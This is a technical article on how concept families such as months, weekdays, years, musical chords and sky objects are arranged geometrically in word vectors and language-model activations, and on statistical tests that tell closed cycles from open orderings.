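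**Closed orderings.** Proposition 1 of the paper says that every component is then a sine or cosine wave over the cycle. To see why, give concept x the value e^{ikx}, where the wave completes a whole number of periods over the cycle. Multiplying by the table gives concept x the value

Σₐ C(a)e^{ik(x+a)} = (Σₐ C(a)e^{ika}) e^{ikx},

where C(a) is the similarity at separation a. The result is the same wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. Similarity is the same forwards and backwards, so k and −k share an eigenvalue, and they combine into a sine and a cosine of equal size. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar link between principal components and Fourier transforms for physical systems on a repeating grid.

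Seven weekdays give three pairs of components, and twelve months give five pairs plus an unpaired component that alternates between plus and minus from month to month. The 0.25 in the four-concept example was unpaired in the same way. Which pair comes first depends on how the similarity decays. Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential fits the month statistics well, except for each month's value with itself. With exponential decay and many concepts, the eigenvalues are close to 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), where σ is the range of the similarity. Slower waves therefore have larger eigenvalues, and the first two components trace a circle. The next pair completes two periods a year, and adding one of its components turns the circle into a saddle, which they call "Calendar Pringles".

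Proposition 3 treats the same exponential decay on an open ordering, a line with two ends that runs from −1 to 1. The components are again waves, but the ends determine their frequencies. The odd-numbered components are sin(kx) with tan k = −σk. The even-numbered ones are cos(kx) minus its mean, and their frequencies satisfy a different equation. Each frequency is higher than the one before, and the eigenvalue formula is the same, so no two eigenvalues are equal. Plotted against each other, any two components trace a Lissajous curve that does not close. The first two give the horseshoe, and the later ones add ripples to it.

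Karkada and colleagues tested both propositions on word vectors built from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve of the predicted shape. When they treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves. Activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, showed a similar circle for the prompt "The month of the year is" and a similar open curve for "In the year".

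Most of the departures from theory have recognizable causes. "May" lies off the circle in word vectors because it is also a verb, and in Gemma the distortion fades once the prompt makes the meaning clear. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length. More generally, the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. The predicted relative sizes and frequencies still fit, but the predicted absolute sizes usually don't.

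### Months without month pairs

The months can form a circle even without the co-occurrences that come from stock phrases such as "December and January". Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which makes the month-by-month part of the table zero. They used 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words and left May out of the PCA. The months still lay on a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted month-by-month values.

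A month's co-occurrence with other words is still enough to place it in the year. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, was not.

Karkada and colleagues also explain why the deletion has so little effect. If N words vary with the time of year, the large eigenvalues of their table, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to N. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries however large N is, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely move.

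This makes it hard to dismiss the closed month circle as an artefact of the plot. The year is a cycle, and thousands of words reflect that. But building word vectors by counting involves no date calculations, so the closed shape alone is not evidence that a model computes with it.

### The same statistics can give different shapes

The shape depends on the network's capacity as well as on the text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) studied this with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia text. When an autoencoder compressed each input to 1,000 numbers, the vectors for the months formed a circle. PCA of the raw month data, with no network, gave the same circle.

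Arranging features in a circle helps the network represent them in fewer dimensions. When December and Christmas have similar vectors, the presence of December strengthens the reconstruction of Christmas, which is usually correct. The overlap therefore carries information here, although the standard account of superposition treats it as noise to filter out. Weight decay, which is common in language-model training, also favours these arrangements.

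Prieto and colleagues varied the number of internal dimensions in networks trained on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the weights no longer showed the cycle, although the data were still cyclic. A missing circle is therefore weak evidence that a family lacks cyclic statistics.

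Some circles do not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo a fixed number, with every pair of numbers appearing only once, so no two numbers were correlated in the data. The numbers still formed circles, because the network used the sine and cosine of an angle to add. The network was 94 per cent accurate when only the directions encoding the sine and cosine were kept, and 3 per cent accurate when they were removed. A second network, trained to give the direction from one American city to another, formed a map in the same way.

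Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. The circle of months in a language model does, so text statistics are enough to explain it. The model could still compute with a circle it learned from the text, and the paper leaves separating these two possibilities in large models to future research.

### Geometric controls

**Eigenvalue pairing** follows from the two propositions: the first two eigenvalues are equal in an evenly spaced closed ordering but not in an open one. Noise keeps measured eigenvalues from tying exactly, and PCA sorts them by size, so even a true pair appears as a descending series. How close two eigenvalues must be to count as a pair depends on how similarity decays. For the exponential decay in Proposition 3, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second approaches 4 when similarity reaches across the whole ordering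 and 1 when it reaches hardly any distance. If similarity in the open row of four falls to a tenth of its value with each step, the eigenvalues are 1.05, 0.94 and 0.85. The first two differ by only 12 per cent, but the second and third differ by nearly as much, so it is more informative to compare the gap within the supposed pair with the gap after it.

The House votes show how two nearly equal eigenvalues can be mistaken for a sign of a circle. The first three eigenvalues were 0.13192, 0.00764 and 0.00634, and the two-party model predicts that the second and third are equal. The first component separates the parties, and each of the other two orders the members of one party. The near-pair therefore comes from two separate lines, even though it occurs in the second and third components, where the weekday circles also tend to appear. Plotting these two components would reveal the mistake,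 since the model places one party along each axis.

For seven equidistant vectors, all six eigenvalues are also tied. Conversely, the ellipse from the previous section has a genuine linear action of C₇ but unequal eigenvalues. The pairing of eigenvalues also doesn't depend on labels, so randomly renaming the days leaves it unchanged.

**The distance between the two ends** does use the labels. In the open row of four, the squared distance from A to D is 1.75, compared with 1 between neighbours. Closing the row reduces it to 1. Distances work better here than inner products because subtracting the mean doesn't change them. For months, the test is whether December is as close to January as it is to November.

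One pair is a small sample, but the tester can use others. January and October are nine steps apart in a list and three steps apart round the year. Fifteen of the 66 pairs of months, and six of the 21 pairs of weekdays, are closer round the cycle than along the list. The tester can check which of the two distances better predicts how far apart the members of each of these pairs are in the model's representation.

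This control doesn't rule out families whose ends are similar for some other reason. A model could place "smallest" and "largest" close together because both are extremes, without representing size as a cycle. A family of equidistant vectors also passes, since all its pairs are as close as neighbours. The test therefore also has to compare the far pairs with pairs at intermediate distances.

The **winding number** counts how many times the points go round the centre. To calculate it, we add up the angles from each concept to the next, including the step from the last to the first, taking the shorter way each time, and divide by 360°. A circle in calendar order has a winding number of 1 or −1, depending on the direction. Weekdays arranged so that each calendar step moves two places round the circle have a winding number of 2 or −2.

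The open row of four and the open random walk both have a winding number of 1, just as a circle does. Centring places the middle of a horseshoe on one side of the origin and both tips on the other, so joining the tips completes a turn. The winding number can reveal a wrong order or frequency, but it cannot distinguish an open horseshoe from a circle.

The size of the last step, from the final concept back to the first, is more informative. In the open walk over seven concepts, that step is 129°, while the others are between 17° and 54°. Gupta and colleagues measured weekday steps of 44° to 60°, so the weekdays have no gap that large. But the angles depend on how the plot's axes are scaled. If an analyst rescales both components of the four-concept example to equal variance, the ends are 103° apart and A and B are 96° apart, so most of the difference disappears.

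Matched open families show what the same procedure does when there is no cycle to find. A researcher can test twelve consecutive years, military ranks or clothing sizes with the same prompts, layers and choice of components used for the months. A score that both the months and the ranks reach is not evidence of closure. In GPT-2, for example, the years of the twentieth century form a ring even though they do not repeat.

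No two families match in every respect. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals as they enlarged their autoencoder. Both families were in order at first, but the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the numerals were still in order. An experimenter who looked only at the larger autoencoder would have found more structure in the numerals, which are an open family, than in the months, which are a closed one. Prieto and colleagues attribute such contrasts to differences in word frequency and correlation, so a fair match needs to consider both.

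Gemma processes years digit by digit, and Karkada and colleagues found similar activations for years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835. An open family can therefore contain a real repeating pattern that comes from how its members are written.

**Simulated open orderings** remove the need to find a perfect match. The tester fits an open decay to the measured similarities, generates many sets of vectors with that decay, and adds noise at the level seen across prompts. Each set has the same number of concepts and prompts per concept as the real family. The tester runs the whole analysis on each set, including any search for the plane with the clearest ring, because searching many planes makes a clear ring more likely to appear by chance. The share of simulated sets that score at least as well as the real family estimates how often an open ordering would score that well.

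Simulating closed orderings in the same way shows whether the test could have detected a cycle. With seven noisy centroids it may not have been able to, and if it couldn't, a negative result would be little evidence against a cycle.

The result holds only for the kinds of open ordering that were simulated. A single smooth row would never have produced the tied second and third eigenvalues of the House votes. A tester who simulated only single rows would therefore have rejected "open ordering" and might have concluded that the legislators formed a cycle. The days of the week also fall into two groups, working days and the weekend, so the simulated families should include groupings like this.

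## Fourier analysis over an ordering of concepts

A Fourier transform over a family of features in calendar order splits the family's geometry into circular components with different frequencies. At frequency 1, each weekday is one seventh of a turn from the next, and at frequency 2, two sevenths. Real families mix several frequencies, and the proportion of each describes the family's shape more exactly than a plot of two components does. But the transform treats every ordering as cyclic, so it returns frequencies even when the last item doesn't lead back to the first.

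### The procedure

1. **Fix the order before looking at the activations.** Any seven points in a plane have some order round their centre, so an order read off a plot will always fit that plot. The calendar supplies one in advance.
2. **Average over prompts** to get one centroid per concept, v₀ to vₙ₋₁.
3. **Centre the family** by subtracting the mean of the centroids. This removes frequency 0, the part that all the concepts share.
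4. **Transform along the order.** For each frequency k, compute

   F(k) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ e^(−2πi·jk/n).

   Frequencies k and n − k describe the same circle in opposite directions, so the energy at k is |F(k)|² + |F(n − k)|². (For an even n, the frequency n/2 has no partner and counts once.) The energies add up to the total squared length of the centroids, which lets the tester report them as shares.
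5. **Measure the phase step**, the angle from each concept to the next. Frequency k predicts steps of 360k/n degrees. The tester should measure them in a plane that PCA found without the labels, since the plane that F(k) itself picks out can show a ring for any order.
6. **Average the Gram matrix over the group**, as described earlier, and compute R², the share of the table's variation that survives:

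   R² = Σ_c n_c(Ḡ_c − Ḡ)² / Σ(Gⱼₖ − Ḡ)²,

   where c runs over the separations, n_c is the number of entries at separation c, Ḡ_c is their average, and Ḡ is the average of the whole table.

The energies and R² measure different things. If C(d) is the average inner product of concepts d steps apart, then |F(k)|² = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/n). The energies therefore depend only on these averages, not on how much individual pairs deviate from them.

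Three very different arrangements of n concepts show how much this matters. On a straight line with unit spacing, the pairs that are d steps apart round the cycle include n − d pairs at distance d and d pairs at distance n − d. Their average squared distance is

[(n − d)d² + d(n − d)²]/n = d(n − d).

The same calculation gives 2d(n − d)/n for an open random walk and d(n − d)/n for a walk that returns to its start. All three results are proportional to d(n − d), so their shares of energy are the same. The table gives the figures for seven concepts, with R² computed over the whole centred Gram matrix.

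| Arrangement | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced circle | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random walk that returns to its start | 66% | 20% | 13% | 100% |
| Open random walk | 66% | 20% | 13% | 57% |
| Straight line | 66% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| All equally far apart | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The tester therefore needs both the share of energy at frequency 1 and R². A family can have most of its energy at frequency 1 even if its features lie on a straight line, and R² can be high without any cyclic structure, as it is for the equidistant points.

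### The months in Wikipedia

Storan and colleagues applied this analysis to the months in text8, a collection of about 17 million words from English Wikipedia. They counted how often each pair of months occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight, and compared the counts with chance using the same measure as Karkada and colleagues. The month vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of the resulting table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

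"May" occurs 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb. To isolate the month, Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence only if a number came just before it, two numbers followed it, or another month was next to it. That left 3,129 occurrences, in line with the other months.

Averaging over the twelve shifts gave an R² of 0.87. The first two components formed a circle at frequency 1, with a median step of 31°, compared with 30° for evenly spaced points. The next two formed a circle at frequency 2, with a median step of 66°, compared with a predicted 60°. Steps can be uneven even when their median is close to the prediction. The first two eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, so the first circle is somewhat stretched, which alone would make its steps vary from about 26° to 35°.

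They then predicted the position of every month from the averaged table. After rotating or reflecting each predicted plane to fit the data, they took the cosine between each month's predicted and actual vectors over the four components. The mean cosine was 0.96, or 0.90 without the filter for "may". When they shuffled the month labels 500 times, the mean was 0.35, and 95 per cent of the shuffles scored below 0.53.

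These vectors come from word counts in a corpus, not from a neural network. Storan and colleagues tested transformer activations only for musical chords and objects in the sky.

Some published measurements on language models cover parts of the procedure. The uneven weekday angles that Gupta and colleagues found are phase steps, and Karkada and colleagues compared Gemma's months with the predicted curves. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) replots the weekdays and months of Mistral 7B in three components instead of two. The shapes that looked like flat circles in two components move up and down along the third. Energy at a second frequency would produce a shape like that, but the plots come without scores, so they don't show how much energy there is or at which frequency.

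### What shuffled labels can reject

Shuffling the labels tests the null hypothesis that a month's name is unrelated to its position. If the real labels score far better than shuffled ones, the tester can reject that hypothesis. But names are also strongly related to positions in an open ordering, which can score well against a closed prediction.

The comparison that Storan and colleagues made between the months and the closed prediction can also be made for an open random walk over twelve concepts in many dimensions. The walk's first two components are a half wave and a full wave. The full wave exactly matches one axis of the predicted circle, and the half wave matches the other fairly well. The cosines are 0.87 or more for the ten interior concepts and 0.69 for the two at the ends, with a mean of 0.91. The walk has no cycle, but it scores nearly as well as the months and far above what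 shuffled labels would be likely to produce.

A high R² doesn't show that an ordering is cyclic either. Suppose twelve concepts lie in an open row and similarity halves with each step. The two ends have almost no similarity, yet averaging around the cycle still gives an R² of 0.94, or 0.82 without the diagonal entries. This is because similarity fades so quickly that only a few pairs near the ends would be noticeably more similar if the row were closed into a cycle. An R² of 0.87 could therefore come from either a cycle or an open row.

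Other measurements from the same experiment do distinguish them. Storan and colleagues calculated each component's purity, the share of its variation at its strongest frequency. A random direction would have a purity of about 0.17 on average.

| Measure | Months in text8 | Open random walk of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the closed prediction | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Purity of components 1 to 4 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.73, 1.00, 0.55, 1.00 |
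| Ratio of each eigenvalue to the next | 1.36, 1.81, 1.16 | 3.93, 2.19, 1.71 |

The first component of the open walk is a half wave, which doesn't fit a whole number of periods, so its purity is only 0.73. The months have no such component. Their eigenvalues also fall into pairs, with a smaller drop within each pair than between pairs, while the ratios for the walk shrink steadily. The purities and eigenvalues therefore suggest that the month table is closed. The comparison with shuffled labels provides little evidence for this, because a line would have given much the same result.

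A shuffle test is still worth running because it catches simpler mistakes. Suppose a model distinguished only working days from the weekend, with the five working days at one point and the two weekend days at another. The calendar order would then have 65 per cent of its energy at frequency 1, but so would every other order that keeps Saturday next to Sunday. A third of all cyclic orders keep those two days together.

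### Seven concepts and twelve

Seven concepts have only three nonzero frequencies, so one of them must hold at least a third of the energy, whatever the data.

Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 each give all seven days separate places on a single circle, but only frequencies 1 and 5 do this for the twelve months. Frequency 2 repeats every six months, frequency 3 every four, and frequency 4 every three. A tester who finds most of the energy at frequency 2 must therefore also find some at another frequency before claiming a cycle of twelve.

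With so few numbers to average, chance produces some fit. If the 21 weekday values were assigned to pairs at random, their three averages would still explain an expected 10 per cent of the variation. For the 66 month pairs and their six averages, the figure is about 8 per cent.

The number of possible orders limits how strong the evidence from a match to the calendar order can be. If an order and its reverse count as one, n concepts have (n − 1)!/2 distinct cyclic orders, which is 360 for the days of the week and 19,958,400 for the months.

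If the calendar order has more energy at frequency 1 than any of the other 359 orders of the weekdays, the p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003. More data about the same seven centroids can't make it smaller. The tester also has to correct for any search they made. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so after a standard correction for trying all of them, the smallest possible p-value is 32/360, or about 0.09. Months have many more possible orders, so the p-value can be much smaller, but a tester who draws only 500 shuffles can't report one below 1/501.

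The count for months makes a coincidence very unlikely, but a row bent into a horseshoe may also fit the calendar order best.

### Fitting a circle and a half circle

Fitting both a closed and an open shape to the same activations is a direct way to tell which kind of ordering they have. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) develops a method for this and applies it to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

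In one of their tasks, a prompt says that three people took a bus, each on a different date, and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". Each activation gets a label y between 0 (1 January) and 1 (31 December), the date that belongs to the correct answer. A candidate shape is a rule for the distance between two labels. With δ for the difference between them, the two most relevant rules are

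- circle: 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ))
- half circle: 2 sin(πδ/2).

The two ends of the year meet on the circle but are as far apart as possible on the half circle. Other candidates include a straight line, a logarithmic line and separate clusters.

For each shape, Tiblias and colleagues first work out ideal coordinates from the distances. They then fit a linear map W that takes activations to those coordinates, in three dimensions. On activations left out of the fit, they calculate the stress,

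S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

where dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance between examples i and j. They report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. A second task about years serves as an open comparison. Its prompts date people's births by historical events between 1900 and 2000 and end with "The oldest is".

| Model | Dates, circle | Dates, half circle | Event years, circle | Event years, half circle |
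|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.210 | 2.035 | 1.669 | 2.071 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.268 | 2.146 | 1.710 | 1.985 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.860 | 2.736 | 1.578 | 1.890 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 2.605 | 2.376 | 1.616 | 1.871 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 1.862 | 1.712 | 0.879 | 0.673 |
| Gemma-2-2b (base) | 2.810 | 2.741 | 0.842 | 0.833 |

The top four models have had instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. In those four, the circle fits best for dates and the half circle fits best for years, as expected, since dates recur and years do not. The base models had only the original training on text. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the circle also fits best for years. Both scores are poor there, so a tester should check how well the best shape fits before drawing conclusions from which shape it is.

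For dates, the circle's stress is only 7 to 20 per cent below the half circle's in these models, if the logarithms are natural. Ordinary cross-validation could not separate the best shape from the next few, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times and found significant differences. But resampling adds no new prompts, and a test that counts each resample as an observation will find almost any difference significant with enough resamples.

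A linear map can bring the ends of an open curve together by discarding the direction that separates them, but it is much harder for one to separate ends that already lie close together. A good score for the circle is therefore weak evidence of closure, and a bad score for the half circle would be stronger evidence. For dates, the half circle scores nearly as well as the circle, which suggests that the start and end of the year remain distinguishable in the models' representations. This may be partly due to the task, since deciding who took a bus first treats the year as a line from January to December.

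Tiblias and colleagues used shuffled labels as a control. For dates, shuffling lowered the circle's score from 1.93 to 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 2.93 to 0.86 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This shows that the method does not find a circle for every labeling. But the half circle scored 2.15 in the Llama model, also far above 1.00, so the control doesn't distinguish between the two shapes.

The shuffling control did expose a weak result for the time of day. A circle fit clock times best in both models, but shuffling only lowered its score from 1.21 to 0.99 in Llama and from 1.04 to 0.98 in Qwen. Without the control, the circular fit would have looked like a finding. The circle was clear at the token for the time itself but had mostly disappeared by the end of the prompt.

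The small-family problem is most extreme when a question has only two possible labels. For a prompt about warm and cold months, six of the seven shapes received exactly the same score, because any of the six can place two clusters at a given distance.

Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise to the first-layer activations, in the small subspace their method had found. Accuracy fell, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore needs information from the subspace the method found. The result doesn't show which shape the model depends on, because noise disturbs a circle, a half circle and a cluster alike.

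### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues avoid the horseshoe problem by using only distances between nearby points. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure the shortest route between two points through these links. They prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby concepts falls with distance in the right way, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the concepts, regardless of how similar distant concepts are.

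Modell and colleagues tried this on the 365 dates of the year, using an OpenAI model that turns a short text into a single vector. Route lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the distance between dates counted the shorter way round the year. They did not fit an open ordering for comparison, but route lengths along an evenly spaced line with unlinked ends would have a correlation of only 0.61 with distances round a circle. This comparison is better evidence that the dates form a closed loop than any shuffle test could give. The links are the weak point of this evidence. Modell and colleagues warn that one false shortcut can cause enormous errors, and a false link between the two ends would make an open curve look closed.

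The same method shows that GPT-2's ring of twentieth-century years is an open curve that bends round. Modell and colleagues took the part of the activations that Engels and colleagues had identified with years, and ranked the years by route length from 1900. The rank correlation with the calendar was over 0.99. On a closed ring, the route length would have risen until about 1950 and then fallen, giving a correlation near zero.

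Route lengths along that curve did not grow in proportion to the number of years between two dates, and recent years lay farther apart than early ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year, the correlation rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the good fit needs a test on another model. If the logarithmic scale is right, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve lengths, so none of them could then represent "one year later" throughout the century. The integers would therefore have no distance-preserving action on the years, even though the years would be in almost perfect order.

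## Tests for larger groups: musical chords and positions in the sky

Moving two days ahead and then three gives the same day as moving three and then two. These shifts commute, but the operations in many larger groups don't. Matrices that represent such a group must also reproduce the effect of order, which gives a tester more equations to check. Researchers have studied two families of this kind, the major and minor chords of Western music and the named objects in the night sky.

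### Two ways to move a chord

Western music divides the octave into twelve steps called semitones and gives notes an octave apart the same name. The notes can therefore be numbered from 0 (C) to 11 (B) and arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock. A major triad is a chord made of a root note and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it. A minor triad is made of a root note and the notes 3 and 7 semitones above it. There are twelve of each, or 24 in all.

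Crans, Fiore and Satyendra (2007), in *Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups*, define two kinds of operation, which apply to each note x of a chord and count modulo 12:

- transposition: Tₙ(x) = x + n
- inversion: Iₙ(x) = −x + n.

Transposition moves a chord up or down without changing whether it is major or minor. Inversion turns major chords into minor ones and minor chords into major ones. For example, I₀ sends C major (0, 4, 7) to (0, 8, 5), which is F minor.

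The order of the operations matters. Moving C major up two semitones gives D major, and applying I₀ to that gives E-flat minor. Applying I₀ first gives F minor, and moving that up two semitones gives G minor. The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form the dihedral group of a regular 12-sided polygon, known in music theory as the T/I group. For any two triads, exactly one operation in the group takes the first to the second, just as exactly one shift takes one month to another.

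Storan and colleagues work out where the chords must lie if their co-occurrence table stays the same under every T/I operation. In each leading plane, moving up one semitone is a rotation by 30h degrees, for some whole number h from 1 to 5, and inversion is a reflection. Number the major triads upwards from C major, and number each minor triad by the inversion that produces it from C major. Then

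- major triad m lies at angle 30h·m + φ
- minor triad n lies at angle 30h·n − φ,

and all 24 are at the same distance from the centre. The theory doesn't predict φ, which depends on the music. Since turning the whole plane shifts all the angles equally, only the difference 2φ has any geometric meaning. The picture is of two twelve-point circles, one twisted relative to the other.

Most of this follows from transposition alone, a cyclic group of order 12. It leaves 26 free numbers in the table: 7 for pairs of major triads, 7 for pairs of minor triads and 12 for mixed pairs. Inversion also requires minor triads to relate to each other exactly as major triads do, which removes 7 of the free numbers and forces the two circles to have equal radii. The T/I group therefore imposes 281 equations on the table's 300 separate entries, and only 7 of them depend on inversion.

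A second, competing group action is also defined on the chords. The operation P swaps C major with C minor, R swaps C major with A minor, and L swaps C major with E minor, with the same pattern in every other key. Crans and colleagues show that these operations generate a group with the same abstract structure as T/I, and that every operation in one group commutes with every operation in the other. But the two groups move the chords differently. Applying R and then L takes C major down a fifth (seven semitones) to F major, but takes A minor up a fifth to E minor. *Non-Commutative Homometry in the Dihedral Groups* (2017) describes the two as the left and right actions of one group on itself. The left and right actions of a commutative group are identical, so there is no such competing action to test for the months.

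### Bach's chorales

Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 Bach chorales. Major and minor triads made up 78 per cent of the chords. The researchers counted how often each pair of triads occurred within three chords of each other, then averaged the resulting table over each candidate symmetry, as they had for the months. R² is again the share of the table's variation that remains after averaging.

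| Symmetry imposed on the table | Free numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion (T/I) | 19 | 0.822 |
| One ring of 24, majors and minors alternating | 13 | 0.699 |
| One ring of 12, each major on top of its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| P, L and R | 19 | 0.442 |
| Unrelated rings of majors and minors | 15 | 0.440 |
| T/I together with P, L and R | 9 | 0.435 |

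The comparison with P, L and R is the most informative because it changes only the action, keeping the abstract group, the chords and the number of free parameters fixed. The score falls by almost half. The claim that "the chords have dihedral symmetry" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies how the group acts on them.

It is less clear whether the data require a noncommutative group. An evenly spaced ring of 24 chords has a commutative group. It satisfies all the T/I equations and six more, which require each major triad to relate to the minor triads on one side of it as it does to those on the other. Adding those six equations worsens the fit by 0.123, far more than noise would explain, so a single smooth ring does not describe the data adequately. But the group of transpositions alone is also commutative, and it necessarily fits at least as well as T/I. The chorales are consistent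 with the full T/I group, which worsens the fit by only 0.008, but they don't rule out the smaller group.

The theory's predictions matched the word vectors with a mean cosine of 0.98 in the first plane (h = 5), 0.94 in the second (h = 2) and 0.80 in the third (h = 3). When h is 5, a semitone is a turn of 150° and a fifth is a turn of −30°, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours, as on the circle of fifths. Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021), in *Chord Embeddings*, had already found this arrangement in word2vec vectors trained on 88,874 songs. Counted along the circle of fifths, the h values 5, 2 and 3 are frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Similarity that decreases smoothly with distance around a closed ring would produce the same sequence.

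None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords reached an R² of 0.822. In the first plane, relabelled chords had a mean cosine of 0.40, and 95 per cent of the relabellings scored below 0.56. As with the months, this test rules out the possibility that the chord names are arbitrary, but not that the chords form an open row, because an open row can also reach a high R².

Purity, the share of a plane's energy at the predicted frequency, is 96 and 87 per cent for the first two planes in the chorales. It would be about 87 and 78 per cent for a random walk along an open row of twelve positions in order of fifths, with each major chord sharing a position with its relative minor. The chorale eigenvalues also come in approximate pairs, which an open row doesn't produce.

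Storan and colleagues also tested the symmetries by fitting each hypothesis to half of the chorales and predicting the vectors for the other half. The raw table did best by a small margin. When the hypotheses were fitted to only 12 chorales, T/I did best, with a mean cosine of 0.892, and the raw table needed about 50 chorales to match it. A badly wrong symmetry would have distorted the table and made the predictions worse.

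### How exact is transposition?

Real music uses some keys more than others. Lahnala and colleagues used songs from a guitar website, and pairs of common chords such as G major and E minor were closer together than rarer pairs such as A-flat major and F minor. Transposition maps the first pair to the second, so an exact symmetry would make the two distances equal.

*Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober, 2026) measures equivariance directly. The researchers trained 64-dimensional vectors for the 24 triads, once on Beethoven piano sonatas and once on Beatles songs. They then shifted every chord by k semitones and looked for the rotation or reflection that best mapped the original vectors onto the shifted ones. An error of zero would mean that transposition acts on the vectors exactly as a rotation or reflection.

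| Training data | Error, original keys | Error, all twelve keys added |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven sonatas | 0.464 | 0.074 |
| Beatles songs | 0.622 | 0.180 |

In the right-hand column, the training data included each sequence in all twelve keys. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues point out that this makes the statistics symmetric by construction. A low error after such training is evidence that the vectors follow their data, but it provides little evidence about music. The large errors in the original keys are compatible with the cosine of 0.98 for Bach, because the cosine covers only the cleanest plane and the errors cover all 64 dimensions.

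In one control, they shuffled the chords within each sequence of the data with all twelve keys. The circle of fifths still appeared, and the error rose only from 0.07 to 0.17. The arrangement seems to depend mostly on which chords appear in the same passage, and less on how one chord moves to the next.

### Chords inside a neural network

Storan and colleagues note that once the table is symmetric, their theorem guarantees the geometry of the word vectors. The cosine of 0.98 therefore checks the approximation but adds little independent evidence. There is no such guarantee for a transformer's activations, so they turned to ChordBERT. He, Smirnov and Li trained this small model to fill in missing chords, using 679,807 progressions, mostly from popular music (*Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections*, 2026). Each chord is a single token, so the input does not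 show that C major and A minor share two notes.

Storan and colleagues ran the chorales through ChordBERT and averaged the activations for each triad at layer 3. The two interleaved circles appeared again. The mean cosine with the prediction was 0.91, compared with 0.29 for relabelled chords. But they chose layer 3 because its first two components had high energy at h = 5, the pattern they were looking for. The comparison with relabelled chords doesn't correct for this selection, because the relabelling was done within the layer they had already picked.

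The experiment also only observed activations, so it doesn't show whether applying the "two semitones up" rotation to them would raise ChordBERT's predicted chord by two semitones.

### A sphere of stars

Positions in the sky involve a continuous group. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models the names of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", none of which mentioned coordinates. They took the activation at the last token, kept its first eight principal components and fitted a linear map from those components to the object's true position on a sphere.

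The test for each object used a map fitted to the others. In six of the seven models, the best layers explained up to 65–85 per cent of the variation in position, with median errors as low as 12–21°. Random guesses would be about 90° off, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°. This test is much harder than fitting a matrix to seven weekdays, because a map from eight components has far too few adjustable numbers to fit 188 objects by chance.

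Astronomers usually record positions as right ascension and declination, the sky's longitude and latitude, so a model might have learned a flat chart of these two numbers. On such a chart, right ascension jumps from 360° back to 0°, so neighbouring stars on either side of the jump lie at opposite edges. The wrap-around test therefore applies here too. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that right ascension as a straight coordinate contributed nothing to the distances between activations, but the coordinates of the sphere did. They also looked for a three-dimensional map, but a star's distance from the centre of the map didn't consistently follow its actual distance.

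The sphere depends heavily on what the sentences ask about. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied sentences, then kept those about immediate neighbours in the night sky because they worked better. With general sentences such as "the temperature of X is", the signal almost vanished from the first eight components.

### Spherical harmonics

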